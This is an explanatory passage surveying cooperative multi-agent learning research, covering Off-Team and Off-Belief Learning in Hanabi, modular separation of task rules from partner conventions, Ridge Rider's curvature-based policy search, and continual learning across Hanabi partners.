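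Cui and colleagues tested two corrections in *Off-Team Learning*. The first, off-team belief learning, trains the belief model on situations that the new policy reaches. The program plays a real game with the new policy, but at each step it draws an imagined hand from the belief model and advances that imagined game by one move of the old policy. The outcome becomes a training example for the next step, so the model learns about unfamiliar positions one move at a time, building on its own earlier predictions. Training directly on the new policy's games would not work, because the model would then learn what the new policy's moves reveal.

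To make the problem more visible, Cui and colleagues gave teams two lives instead of three and removed a check that normally rejects impossible hands, such as one containing a red card that a hint has ruled out. In this version, the ordinary belief model produced a possible hand at only about 83% of steps during level-1 training, compared with more than 99.5% for the corrected model. The corrected model raised the level-1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check in place, the gain was smaller, from 20.17 to 21.05, so the benefit depends largely on how well a program already filters out impossible hands.

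The second correction, off-team off-belief learning, trains the agent itself with a wider range of partners. Ordinary training would teach the agent those partners' conventions. OBL avoids this because it treats their moves as if $\pi_0$ had made them and calculates its targets in imagined games, so the extra partners only change which situations the agent practises. In the standard game, practice with neighbouring levels accounts for most of the improvement at level 5, since it raised the cross-play score to 24.24 even without a better belief model. Ordinary OBL had peaked at 24.10, at level 3.

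Cui and colleagues also tried adding 3,200 recorded games played by a particular test partner. The score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot, but chance could explain both gains, given the margins of error. The agents did lose the team's last life 25% less often with Rank Bot and 29% less often with Clone Bot. Cui and colleagues describe both corrections as heuristics that do not converge to the exact solution, and both still need a resettable simulator.

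### Doing without the simulator

OBL can also be trained without resets, though less efficiently. In Hu and colleagues' direct version, all players follow $\pi_0$ up to some move and $\pi_1$ afterwards, and the program updates the policy only at the switch. To train the tenth move when $\pi_0$ is random, for example, the players first make nine random moves. The hidden cards then have the right probabilities, so the program needs neither a belief model nor resets. In small games, this version is certain to find the OBL policy as long as $\pi_0$ sometimes tries every action.

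The drawback is that random play seldom reaches the positions that matter in good play. This should matter less from level 2 onwards, because $\pi_0$ is then a competent policy, but Hu and colleagues used fictitious transitions for all their Hanabi levels.

Other researchers have changed how they obtain the belief. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses exact beliefs, which avoids the belief model's errors but keeps the fictitious transitions. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) trains one belief model on games played by many policies and tests it on unseen policies. This could make the model more reliable with unfamiliar play, but the model estimates what partners' moves reveal, which level-1 OBL deliberately ignores. *The Convention Gap* calculates the literal reading of hints exactly and checks whether finished players depart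 from that reading, so it needs no training.

The methods that rival OBL's Hanabi scores without a resettable simulator are alternatives to OBL rather than versions of it. They include k-level reasoning and self-play with added randomness. In the tests by Forkel and colleagues, one such self-play run took more than 40 hours on one GPU, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of OBL.

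## Learning the rules of a task separately from a partner's conventions

Other-Play, k-level reasoning and Off-Belief Learning all try to keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's play. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, instead assume that every partner has conventions, and look for a way to learn them without relearning the whole game. A basketball player who joins a new team has to learn its hand signals but already knows how to dribble. Their network similarly represents the rules of the task and a partner's conventions in separate parts.

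### One good arm or two

Their running example is a four-arm version of the lever game, in which two players earn a point only if they both pull the same good arm. Which arms are good depends on the context, which both players can see. In context A only the first arm is good, so any sensible partner can choose it from the rules alone. In context B the second and fourth arms are both good. The rules exclude the other two arms, but the players need a convention to choose between the second and fourth.

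Suppose the task changes so that the third arm is the good one in context A, while context B stays the same. Two players who had settled on the second arm in context B have no reason to stop pulling it.

Shih and colleagues make this precise for tasks that share states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards. For a task with reward $R$, they write $Q_s^R(a_p)$ for the highest total reward still possible from state $s$ if the partner takes action $a_p$ and the agent chooses the best action to go with it. The convention of partner $i$ is a function $\rho^i(s, Q_s^R)$ that maps the state and these values to an action. If two tasks give the same values at a state, the partner takes the same action there in both.

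### The two modules

The task module $g^t$ takes in the state and produces a probability for each of the agent's actions, along with a set of numbers $z$ that summarizes the state. Each partner $i$ has its own module $g^p_i$, which sees only $z$ and produces a second set of probabilities. The agent's policy with that partner is the product of the two, divided by $Z_i$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

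$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g^t(a \mid s)\; g^p_i(a \mid z)$$

Suppose that in context B the task module gives the second and fourth arms a probability of 0.5 each, and that one partner's module gives the second arm 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The agent then pulls the second arm 99% of the time and never pulls the first or third. In context A the task module gives the first arm a probability of 1, so the partner module has no influence.

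Nothing in the product itself forces this division of labour. The task module could give every arm the same probability and leave the partner modules to learn the rules as well as the conventions, and the agent would play equally well with its training partners. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the distance between the task module's output and the agent's average policy over its $n$ partners:

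$$D(s) = \sum_{a} \Big|\, g^t(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s) \Big|$$

Training minimizes the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $D(s)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the agent has learned to respond well to each partner, averaging its action probabilities over partners gives the average best response. In context B, if half the partners pull the second arm and half the fourth, this average gives each of those arms a probability of 0.5, as in the example.

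### What the average keeps

Shih and colleagues prove a lemma in support of this choice. If the agent's best responses are deterministic, the average best response over partners is a sufficient statistic of the distribution of best responses, meaning that it keeps all the information in that distribution. The proof is short. When each partner action $a_p$ calls for exactly one response $f'(s, a_p)$, the probability that a newly drawn partner calls for action $a_e$ is

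$$P\big[f'(s, \rho(s, Q_s^R)) = a_e\big] = p(a_e)$$

and $p(a_e)$ is the entry for $a_e$ in the average.

Without the condition, the average can hide differences between partners. It is the same whether half the partners call for the second arm every time and the other half for the fourth, or every partner calls for an even mixture of the two.

The lemma also covers only one state at a time. Suppose a second context also had two good arms, and each partner always pulled either the lower-numbered or the higher-numbered good arm in both contexts. Seeing a partner's choice in one context would then reveal its choice in the other, but the two averages would be 0.5 and 0.5 whether or not the choices were linked. Shih and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a partner's choices in different states are unrelated.

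The task module also cannot distinguish a rule from a convention that all the training partners share. If they all pulled the second arm in context B, it would learn to avoid the fourth arm as if the rules forbade it. This does no harm as long as new partners come from the same distribution as the training partners, which the method assumes. People also have both partner-specific and shared conventions. *From partners to populations*, a 2021 model of how people coordinate, describes how they move from pacts with one partner to conventions they expect strangers to follow.

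### What is zero-shot and what is not

For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, starts a fresh partner module and trains both on games with that partner. At first the fresh module favours no action. In the four-arm game, the agent would therefore start out matching its new partner every time in context A and about half the time in context B, while an untrained network would match a quarter of the time in each. The agent needs less practice than an untrained network, but it still needs some, so this is not zero-shot coordination.

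The task module alone is not meant to be the best policy for a first meeting. If 80% of partners pulled the second arm in context B, an agent that chose arms at the same rates as the partners would match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, while one that always pulled the second arm would match 80% of the time.

To learn a new task, the agent instead freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module. Suppose it has learned an old task with ten partners. After retraining the task module on the new task with five of them, it can play the new task with the other five without any practice. This works if the task module still produces the same $z$ wherever the values have not changed, so that the frozen modules respond as before.

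Shih and colleagues call this last step zero-shot. The agent has already played with each partner and practised the new task, so only the combination is new. In the problem that Hu and colleagues defined, the agent has never played with its partner before.

### Whether people carry conventions over

The method depends on partners keeping their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people, who played the four-arm game online from separate rooms. After each try they saw what the other had pulled, and they had no other way to communicate. Each pair had five tries at three contexts and then went straight on to a second task with three more. The pairs' individual choices give these totals for the first try:

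| Context | Pairs matching on a good arm, first task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| One good arm, which then changes | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Two good arms, both then replaced | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| The same two good arms in both tasks | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

Nearly every pair coordinated immediately when the set of good arms stayed the same, but when it changed, pairs did about as well as two people choosing at random between the good arms. Twenty-two pairs had agreed on an arm by their fifth try in the third context, and in 21 of them both partners pulled that arm again in the second task.

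Some of this success could come from individual habit. Of those 22 pairs, 18 had settled on the second arm and four on the fourth, so two people taken from different pairs would have matched about 69% of the time by repeating their earlier choice. The study did not include a group that changed partners, and it tested only pairs of people. Conventions may form less easily between a person and a machine. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs that described images to each other, and found that people working with a language model often proposed conventions that the model did not adopt.

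### The three experiments

Shih and colleagues trained the network on a larger arm game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. They compared it with three baselines:

- **One shared network** for all training partners, updated with the average of what each partner's games suggest.
- **A modular network without the average**, which has a separate module for each partner but does not represent the average best response.
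- **First-order MAML**, a meta-learning method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new partner quickly.

The arm game had four contexts and eight arms, and one to four of the contexts had two good arms. In the block-placing task, only the first player sees the goal pattern, which has one red and one blue block on a two-by-two grid. The first player moves the red block, the second moves the blue one, and each correctly placed block earns 10 points. The game lasts six turns, so the first player has time to use its opening move as a signal. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, Bob, the first player, opens by putting the red block horizontally opposite the blue block's target, and later moves it to its own target. Alice has learned to read this signal, so she places the blue block correctly without seeing the goal.

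| Task | Training partners | New partners | Known partners, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm game | 10 self-play or 4 hand-designed | 10 or 4 | Hand-designed only |
| Block placing | 6 self-play or 3 hand-designed | 6 or 6 | Hand-designed only |
| Small Hanabi | 4 self-play | 4 | Not tested |

With new partners, the network with the penalty generally adapted best. This also held in the arm game for partners built from the choices people made in the study. The task module came closest to the true average response at $\lambda = 0.5$. Even without the penalty, it came closer than the shared network and MAML, so the architecture alone accounts for part of the separation. Making $z$ smaller had no clear benefit.

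The network also beat the modular baseline when the task changed but the partners were already known. In block placing, for instance, the red block now had to go on a cell that was empty in the goal pattern, while the signal for the blue block could stay the same. Shih and colleagues programmed these partners to keep their conventions, so the test shows that the network can exploit conventions that persist, but they did not test whether learned partners would keep theirs.

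The Hanabi test involved further adaptation to new partners and used a much easier version of the game, with one colour, five ranks, two cards per hand and a maximum score of 5 points instead of 25. With one colour there are no colours to permute, which removes the symmetry behind many of the incompatible codes in full Hanabi.

Adapting can take far more training in the full game. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) continued training strong Hanabi agents with partners from other methods, and found that the agents needed millions of samples of play to adapt well. Off-Belief Learning agents usually adapted no faster than agents trained with plain independent Q-learning. None of these agents kept the rules of the game separate from their partners' conventions, so a reusable task module might save a lot of training, but the one-colour test is too small to show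 whether it would.

### Later attempts at the separation

The first assumption to fail was that choices in different states are unrelated. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) trained 16 partners by self-play on an arm game with 1,000 contexts and ten arms, then tried to describe each partner with a short list of numbers. Three numbers per partner fit poorly, with a loss of 37.90. Four reduced the loss to 22.09, and more did not help. Four numbers could not have captured so much of a partner's behaviour across 1,000 contexts if its choices had been unrelated.

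One model uses two networks. The first turns the partner's identity into a short vector, the second turns the state into a matrix, and multiplying the two gives a score for each action. For a new partner, only the first network needs further training. The model is trained on recorded games, without access to the rewards.

In a test on the cooking game Overcooked, 50 people each played twice with each of five agents. The new model scored 26 in the second game, while the modular policy, one of the baselines, stayed below 20. The new model still needs partner identities during training, and it needs to play with each new partner. It also assumes that partners come from one distribution. Its Hanabi test had four players but again only one colour.

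Other work reduces the need for retraining. *RILI* (2022) keeps the agent's learned behaviour fixed and retrains only its model of the partner, which adapted within 500 interactions. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) needs no retraining. Its network uses recent games with the partner to predict the best response, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar partner without being told the partner's identity. It starts with no record of the partner and improves over several games, which makes it few-shot. Because the task stays fixed, the method has no separate knowledge of the partner to carry to another task. *RecBayes* (2025) includes experiments in which the agent must identify both the team and the task, but the possible teams follow a few set strategies.

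Two methods from 2026 do carry knowledge of a partner from one task to another, but only knowledge of the partner's abilities. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates what the team would do if the partner had various abilities, and keeps the abilities that best explain what happened. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches its future partner carry an object with another robot, infers the partner's physical limits, and then works with it on a new task without practice. Both methods need a model of how the task works. Neither would help in context B, where the partner can pull either arm. Tisnikar and colleagues note that partner models reusable across many tasks have received little attention, if any.

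Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closest to handling unfamiliar partners and new tasks together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They train one agent with many partners in many environments, without telling it who the partner is, and have it predict the next state of the game. In a foraging game with an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal locations, it scored about twice as much as agents trained by self-play across environments. The agent doesn't need to know its partners' identities or retrain with each one, but it has a single internal representation of both partner and environment instead of separate modules. The information about the partner is mostly about general skill level. Zhang and colleagues leave separating the two kinds of information to future work.

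## Ridge Rider, which searches for policies along the curvature of the loss

*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) is for agents that play no practice games together, whereas the agents that Shih and colleagues trained need some games with a new partner to learn its conventions. Unlike Other-Play, it does not need a list of the game's symmetries. Each designer's program searches for many different policies, records the route to each, and keeps one that it can reach again by the same route in a fresh run.

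### Slope and curvature

A policy depends on a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network or a preference for each lever. Training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which in a cooperative game is the negative of the score. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and takes a small step downhill. The list of slopes is the gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$.

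The Hessian $\mathcal{H}$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how each slope changes as each parameter moves:

$$\mathcal{H}_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

An eigenvector $e$ of the Hessian is a direction in which a small step changes the gradient only along that same direction. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures the curvature there:

$$\mathcal{H}e = \lambda e$$

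The loss curves upwards along $e$ if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if $\lambda$ is negative. At a saddle point every slope is zero, but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. A mountain pass has this shape, because the road descends ahead and behind while the ground climbs to the left and right.

Gradient descent started near a saddle tends to leave it in the same direction each time. With step size $\alpha$, each step multiplies a small displacement along eigenvector $i$ of the Hessian by $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, so displacement along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue soon outgrows the rest. Restarting many times from the same saddle therefore yields few different solutions. Ridge Rider separately follows each direction of negative curvature, which Parker-Holder and colleagues call a ridge.

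### Following a ridge

The search has five steps:

1. Find a starting point where the slopes are close to zero and the policy treats symmetric options alike.
2. Compute the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and number them, starting with the most negative. Each can be followed in two opposite directions.
3. Take a small step along one of them, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha e$.
4. Recompute the eigenvectors at the new point, and continue along the one that overlaps most with the previous direction. Repeat until the ridge turns too sharply or the policy stops improving.
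5. Branch again from there, until no direction of negative curvature remains. Gradient descent can then finish the job.

The program records the index, counting from zero, of the eigenvector it chose at each branching point, and this record is the policy's fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint (0, 3) means the program followed the first ridge from the start and then the fourth ridge from the next branching point.

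Parker-Holder and colleagues call the starting point the maximally invariant saddle. If a policy is a table of action probabilities, the program can find this saddle without knowing the symmetries by minimizing

$$|\nabla J(\theta)| - c\,H(\pi_\theta), \qquad c > 0$$

where $J$ is the score and $H$ is the policy's entropy. A policy that favours one of several identical levers is more predictable than one that treats them alike, so the second term removes the preference.

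Small steps along a ridge lower the loss as long as the eigenvalue stays negative and the eigenvectors keep pointing broadly the same way. A stricter theorem in the paper also limits the step size in proportion to the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, so it guarantees nothing for directions that share an eigenvalue. In NeurIPS's *Ridge Rider* reviews (2020), one reviewer doubted that the theorem's assumption about the gradient would hold in practice.

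### Four levers

A small game illustrates how curvature relates to coordination. Two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of the first three levers scores 1 point, and a match on the fourth scores 0.5. Strangers who try for the full point match one time in three, so they do better if both pull the fourth lever.

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities with which the two players pull lever $i$, and $r_i$ its payoff. Each player has a preference $\theta_i$ for every lever, and the probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\theta_i)$. The score and its slope for the first player are

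$$J = \sum_i r_i p_i q_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i q_i - J)$$

The slope is zero when every lever gives the same average score with this partner. That happens when both players pull each of the three identical full-point levers with probability 0.2 and the fourth, half-point lever with probability 0.4, since $1 \times 0.2 = 0.5 \times 0.4$.

It is also a saddle. The loss rises if the players' preferences shift in opposite ways, and falls if they shift together. Working out the Hessian gives three directions of negative curvature:

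| Shift in both players' preferences | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Fourth lever against the other three | −0.064 |
| First lever against the second | −0.040 |
| Third lever against the first and second | −0.040 |

The two directions that distinguish the identical levers have the same eigenvalue. Swapping the names of levers 2 and 3 turns the direction "first against second" into "first against third" but leaves the game and the starting point unchanged, so the curvature must be the same in both directions. Any combination of these directions also has this curvature, so a program may return any perpendicular pair of them. The second ridge may therefore lead to lever 1 in one run and lever 3 in another.

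No other lever is equivalent to the fourth. Its direction has a distinct eigenvalue, so that direction comes first in every run. Following it one way leads both players to choose the fourth lever, for a score of 0.5, and following it the other way leads them to choose evenly among the other three, for a score of 1/3.

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose a policy has $n$ parameters, and $N$ groups of $m$ parameters each are interchangeable, with $N$ greater than 2. At any point that treats the groups alike, the Hessian has at most

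$$n - m(N-2)$$

distinct eigenvalues. In the four-lever game there are eight parameters, four for each player. The three identical levers form three groups of two, so there can be at most six distinct eigenvalues. There are in fact five, counting zero and the two positive ones.

With only two interchangeable options, the formula allows every eigenvalue to be different. If two robots can pass on the left or the right, a single direction separates the options, and it gets the same number in every run. Following that direction one way leads to "left", and following it the other way leads to "right". The fingerprint does not record which way the program went, so it does not determine which option the program chooses.

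### Choosing a ridge by cross-play

The program does not need to inspect the eigenvalues to find out which ridges are reproducible. Each designer runs the whole search $N$ times and tests the results on one another. For every fingerprint $\Psi$, each run keeps whichever of the two opposite directions scores higher in self-play. The designer then selects the fingerprint with the best average score across all pairs of runs:

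$$\Psi^* = \arg\max_\Psi\ \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(\pi^1_{i,\Psi},\, \pi^2_{j,\Psi})$$

In the four-lever game, the policy from the first ridge scores 0.5 in every pairing. Policies from the other ridges score 1 when two runs reach the same lever and 0 when they don't, so they average about a third. The designer deploys the policy from the first ridge, and a second designer who follows the same procedure does the same.

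Training directly for a high cross-play score would not work, because runs rewarded for playing well together would adapt to one another and become one large self-play team with conventions no outsider shares. Parker-Holder and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Ridge Rider uses cross-play only to select from a finite set of policies that are already trained.

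The selection works only if one designer's runs differ from each other as two designers' runs would. Each run therefore starts from different random parameters before it looks for the saddle. If the software always returned eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue in the same order, one designer's runs would all choose the same arbitrary lever, and a second designer who had labeled the levers differently would choose another.

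Designers may also need to agree on implementation details such as the scale of the parameters, because curvature depends on it. If a program made the preference for the fourth lever half as sensitive, the eigenvalue of that lever's direction would change from −0.064 to −0.028, and the direction would move from first place to third. This would do no harm in the four-lever game, because each designer compares fingerprints only among its own runs and would still find the fourth lever best. But if two reproducible ridges led to equally good but incompatible policies, small differences between programs could determine which one each designer picks. Such cases remain unresolved in the stricter task that Treutlein and colleagues propose, where designers share no parameters or code.

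### The harder lever game

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the selection rule on a harder version of the ten-lever game. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. The 0.6 lever is the worst choice in self-play and the best between strangers:

| Policy | With its training partner | With a stranger following the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven levers that pay 1 | 1 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |
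| One of the two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The lever that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

They ran the search 25 times and repeated the whole experiment five times to estimate the error. The first ridge led to the 0.6 lever and had the highest average cross-play score, 0.6, which is the best possible. Two other ridges led to the 0.8 levers, and the remaining seven led to levers worth 1 point. *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2020), a plainer account of the work, describes the 0.8 ridges as a 50-50 bet and most of the others as a jumble.

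With only two runs, each of the game's seven full-point ridges would have about a one-in-seven chance of leading both runs to the same lever. A ridge that did so would score 1 and beat the 0.6 lever. With 25 runs, such a coincidence is very unlikely.

The test supports the central claim, since the program was never told which levers were interchangeable. But the game has one simultaneous move, ten options and no hidden information, and the program could calculate every score and derivative exactly. Other-Play finds the same lever if it is given the game's symmetries.

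### What a large network would cost

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would fill about four terabytes at four bytes each. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the time to compute all the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, and the exact method repeats the calculation after every step.

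Parker-Holder and colleagues also give an approximate version that never stores the Hessian. It relies on Hessian-vector products, which give the effect of the Hessian on one direction $v$:

$$\mathcal{H}v = \nabla\big((\nabla\mathcal{L})\cdot v\big)$$

Standard software can compute this for roughly the price of a few gradients, and the result has only a million entries. Multiplying a vector by the Hessian again and again brings out the eigenvectors at the extremes of the range. To follow a ridge after each step, the program then adjusts $e$ and $\lambda$ to reduce

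$$\left|\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathcal{H}\frac{e}{|e|} - \frac{e}{|e|}\right|^2$$

which is zero when $e$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$.

The approximate version still needs many such products. In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2021) tested it on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. With the original eigenvector estimator, the network reached 11% accuracy after 10,000 products, 83% after 100,000 and 91% after a million. With their own estimator, it reached 19%, 89% and 93%. They note that ordinary gradient descent easily trains the same network to 100% accuracy on its training data, though it isn't meant to find a variety of solutions.

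Each branching point multiplies the number of policies. If a search follows six ridges in both directions at each of three successive branching points, it ends with $12^3 = 1{,}728$ policies. Repeating it 25 times for the cross-play test brings the total to 43,200. When eigenvalues repeat, the search could reduce this total by following only one ridge from each set, but only if the program can recognize the repeats.

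Equal eigenvalues would be hard to recognize in a game such as Hanabi. A program can only estimate the score from sampled games with shuffled decks, and estimates of second derivatives are especially noisy. The estimates of equal eigenvalues would differ slightly, and nearby eigenvalues could switch order. Following the "third ridge" might then lead to different policies in different runs, even without any symmetry. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many samples for this reason. Parker-Holder and colleagues add that scaling up would also require better ways to find eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie away from the extremes, and to follow them reliably.

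### Tests outside coordination

The other evidence for Ridge Rider comes from tests with a single learner, where the aim is to find varied solutions. In one test, an agent moved through a branching tree and earned a reward of 10 or −1 at the end of each path. The test used 20 trees at each of four depths. Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of the rewarding paths, while gradient descent found at most half. Ridge Rider also found more than the baseline when the loss was estimated from 100 sampled games, most clearly in the shallow trees. Parker-Holder and colleagues call that result only indicative, because the task is a toy problem.

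The approximate version reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits. The choice of first ridge affected which digits the network learned early. Ridges with strongly negative curvature led it to recognize 0 and 1 first, and ridges past the thirtieth led it to recognize 8 first. A network that kept to the original direction instead of following the ridge as it turned never passed 90% accuracy.

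Another supervised test was closer to coordination. Two players received different sets of coloured digits and had to learn the same features without communicating. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but its relation to the label reversed in testing. Chance was 50% and the best possible score was 75%. Ridge Rider looked for directions in which the loss had the same curvature for both sets, and scored 58.4% on the test images. Ordinary training relied on colour and scored 17.8%, while a method designed for such problems scored 65.7%. The players had to agree on how to classify images, but they did not play a game together.

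The reviewers disagreed about whether the eigenvectors were worth computing. One praised the fingerprint as a clever way to identify compatible policies, but suspected that random downhill directions might give as much variety. The NeurIPS meta-review also listed the lack of such a comparison as a shortcoming. The published paper includes one, in which random downhill directions never exceeded 30% accuracy on the digits. Random directions also have a drawback for coordination, because a second run couldn't reproduce their order.

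### Successors

Lorraine and colleagues extended the method to games in which the players have different losses. The counterpart of the Hessian is then no longer symmetric, and its eigenvalues can be complex numbers, so the original procedure does not apply. Their Generalized Ridge Rider looks instead for starting points from which nearly identical training runs drift apart quickly. It measures the drift with a quantity based on the Lyapunov exponent, a standard tool for studying chaotic systems:

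$$\hat\lambda_k(\omega_0, d) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k} \log\left(d^\top A_j^\top A_j\, d\right)$$

Here $\omega_0$ is the starting point for both players' parameters and $d$ is the direction of a tiny initial difference. The matrix $A_j$ describes how training step $j$ stretches or shrinks such differences. The program searches for a starting point with a high value, then branches along the directions in which runs separate fastest.

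The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, each with five parameters, repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The method found both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while plain gradient descent from 20 random starts found only defection. An earlier version by Lorraine, Parker-Holder and colleagues used the same game and several toy problems. The later paper adds image classifiers and generative networks. It mentions Hanabi as a motivation but does not test cross-play between separately trained partners.

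Neither version has therefore been applied to a large coordination problem. In 2021, Cui and colleagues wrote that Ridge Rider does not need to be given the symmetries, but described it as extremely compute-intensive and not yet scaled to large reinforcement-learning problems. Wolski and colleagues' August 2026 list of earlier evaluations of zero-shot methods did not include Ridge Rider.

Later work has pursued the same aim in other ways. In 2025, Muglich and colleagues introduced learned relabellings, which they believe were the first symmetry-based method to improve zero-shot coordination without privileged information about the game. Ridge Rider had already worked in the lever game without being given the symmetries, but it used exact derivatives, which require the full table of payoffs, whereas Muglich and colleagues needed only simulated play. Forkel and colleagues trained compatible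 agents in Hanabi using only first derivatives, by rewarding randomness throughout training instead of only at the start.

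## Lifelong Hanabi, where one agent learns from a sequence of trained partners

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) start from a large collection of trained Hanabi agents, whereas Ridge Rider trains all its candidate policies itself. They train one agent from the collection with several others, one after another. Their paper, *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, treats this as lifelong learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and must stay good at the earlier ones. Each new partner is a task. They hope that an agent that has learned several sets of conventions will also cope with partners it has never met.

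### One learner and five partners

Nekoei and colleagues trained more than 100 agents through self-play and used 100 of them to measure cross-play, ten from each of ten methods. Each method's ten agents cover five network designs, with two seeds per design. The methods build on three learning algorithms: independent Q-learning (IQL), the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) and value decomposition networks (VDN). VDN trains both players together on the sum of their value estimates. Some versions add Other-Play, some add the auxiliary task of predicting one's own cards, and one version of SAD adds both.

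In each experiment, an IQL agent from the pool, the learner, trains with five partners in turn, for at most 200 million steps each. Only the learner changes during this training. It then plays with 20 agents it has not met, two from each method, without further training.

Partners are divided into an easy set and a hard set, and the learner starts from much lower scores with the hard set. Nekoei and colleagues looked for partners that also scored poorly with one another, so that the learner could learn something different from each.

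### Measuring forgetting and generalisation

Suppose a learner trains with partners A, B and C, and plays with all three after each stage. Scores are fractions of Hanabi's 25 points:

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training with A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After training with B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After training with C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The final average score is $(0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6$. Forgetting is the drop from the learner's best earlier score with a partner to its current one, averaged over all partners but the latest. The learner lost 0.4 with A and 0.2 with B, so its forgetting is 0.3. With $a_{l,j}$ for the score with partner $j$ after training with partner $l$, forgetting after partner $t$ is

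$$F_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\Big(\max_{l<t} a_{l,j} - a_{t,j}\Big)$$

The generalisation improvement score is the average increase in the learner's score with agents outside the training sequence, measured from the start of the sequence to the end. If the learner's score rose from 0.2 to 0.6 with one unseen agent and from 0.4 to 0.6 with another, the result is $(0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3$.

A low forgetting score is good only if the average score is also high, because a learner that never improves with any partner has nothing to forget.

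### Three ways to limit forgetting

**Experience replay** keeps recorded games from earlier partners. Each network update draws half its data from the current partner and half from all earlier partners combined.

**A-GEM** (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses the recorded games as a check. It computes one gradient $g$ for the current partner and another, $g_{ref}$, for the earlier ones. If $g^\top g_{ref}$ is negative, an update that helps with the current partner would hurt with the earlier ones, so the program removes the conflicting part:

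$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{ref}}{g_{ref}^\top g_{ref}}\; g_{ref}$$

**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) needs no recorded games. It estimates how important each network weight $\theta_i$ was for playing with earlier partners, and adds a penalty to the loss for moving important weights away from their old values $\theta_i^*$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The offline version adds a separate penalty for each earlier partner, while the online version keeps a single running estimate.

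### Results with the hard partners

Nekoei and colleagues ran each method with two optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, and Adam adjusts it for each weight. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Method | Average, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Average, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
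| Plain sequential training | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| EWC, offline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| EWC, online | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With Adam, plain sequential training ended with a score of 0.39, or just under 10 of 25 points. Online EWC raised this to 0.55, and A-GEM did not help. Training with all five partners at once reached 0.70, which Nekoei and colleagues treat as the upper limit because the agent forgets nothing when every partner stays available.

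SGD reduced forgetting for every sequential method, but probably because the learner changed less. With SGD, the learner reached only 0.50 even when it trained with all partners at once, and none of the methods designed to prevent forgetting beat plain sequential training.

The learner recovered some of the lost cooperation with only 50 updates on games with a partner before the test. The Adam score rose from 0.39 to 0.52 for plain training and from 0.55 to 0.63 for online EWC. Further updates added little.

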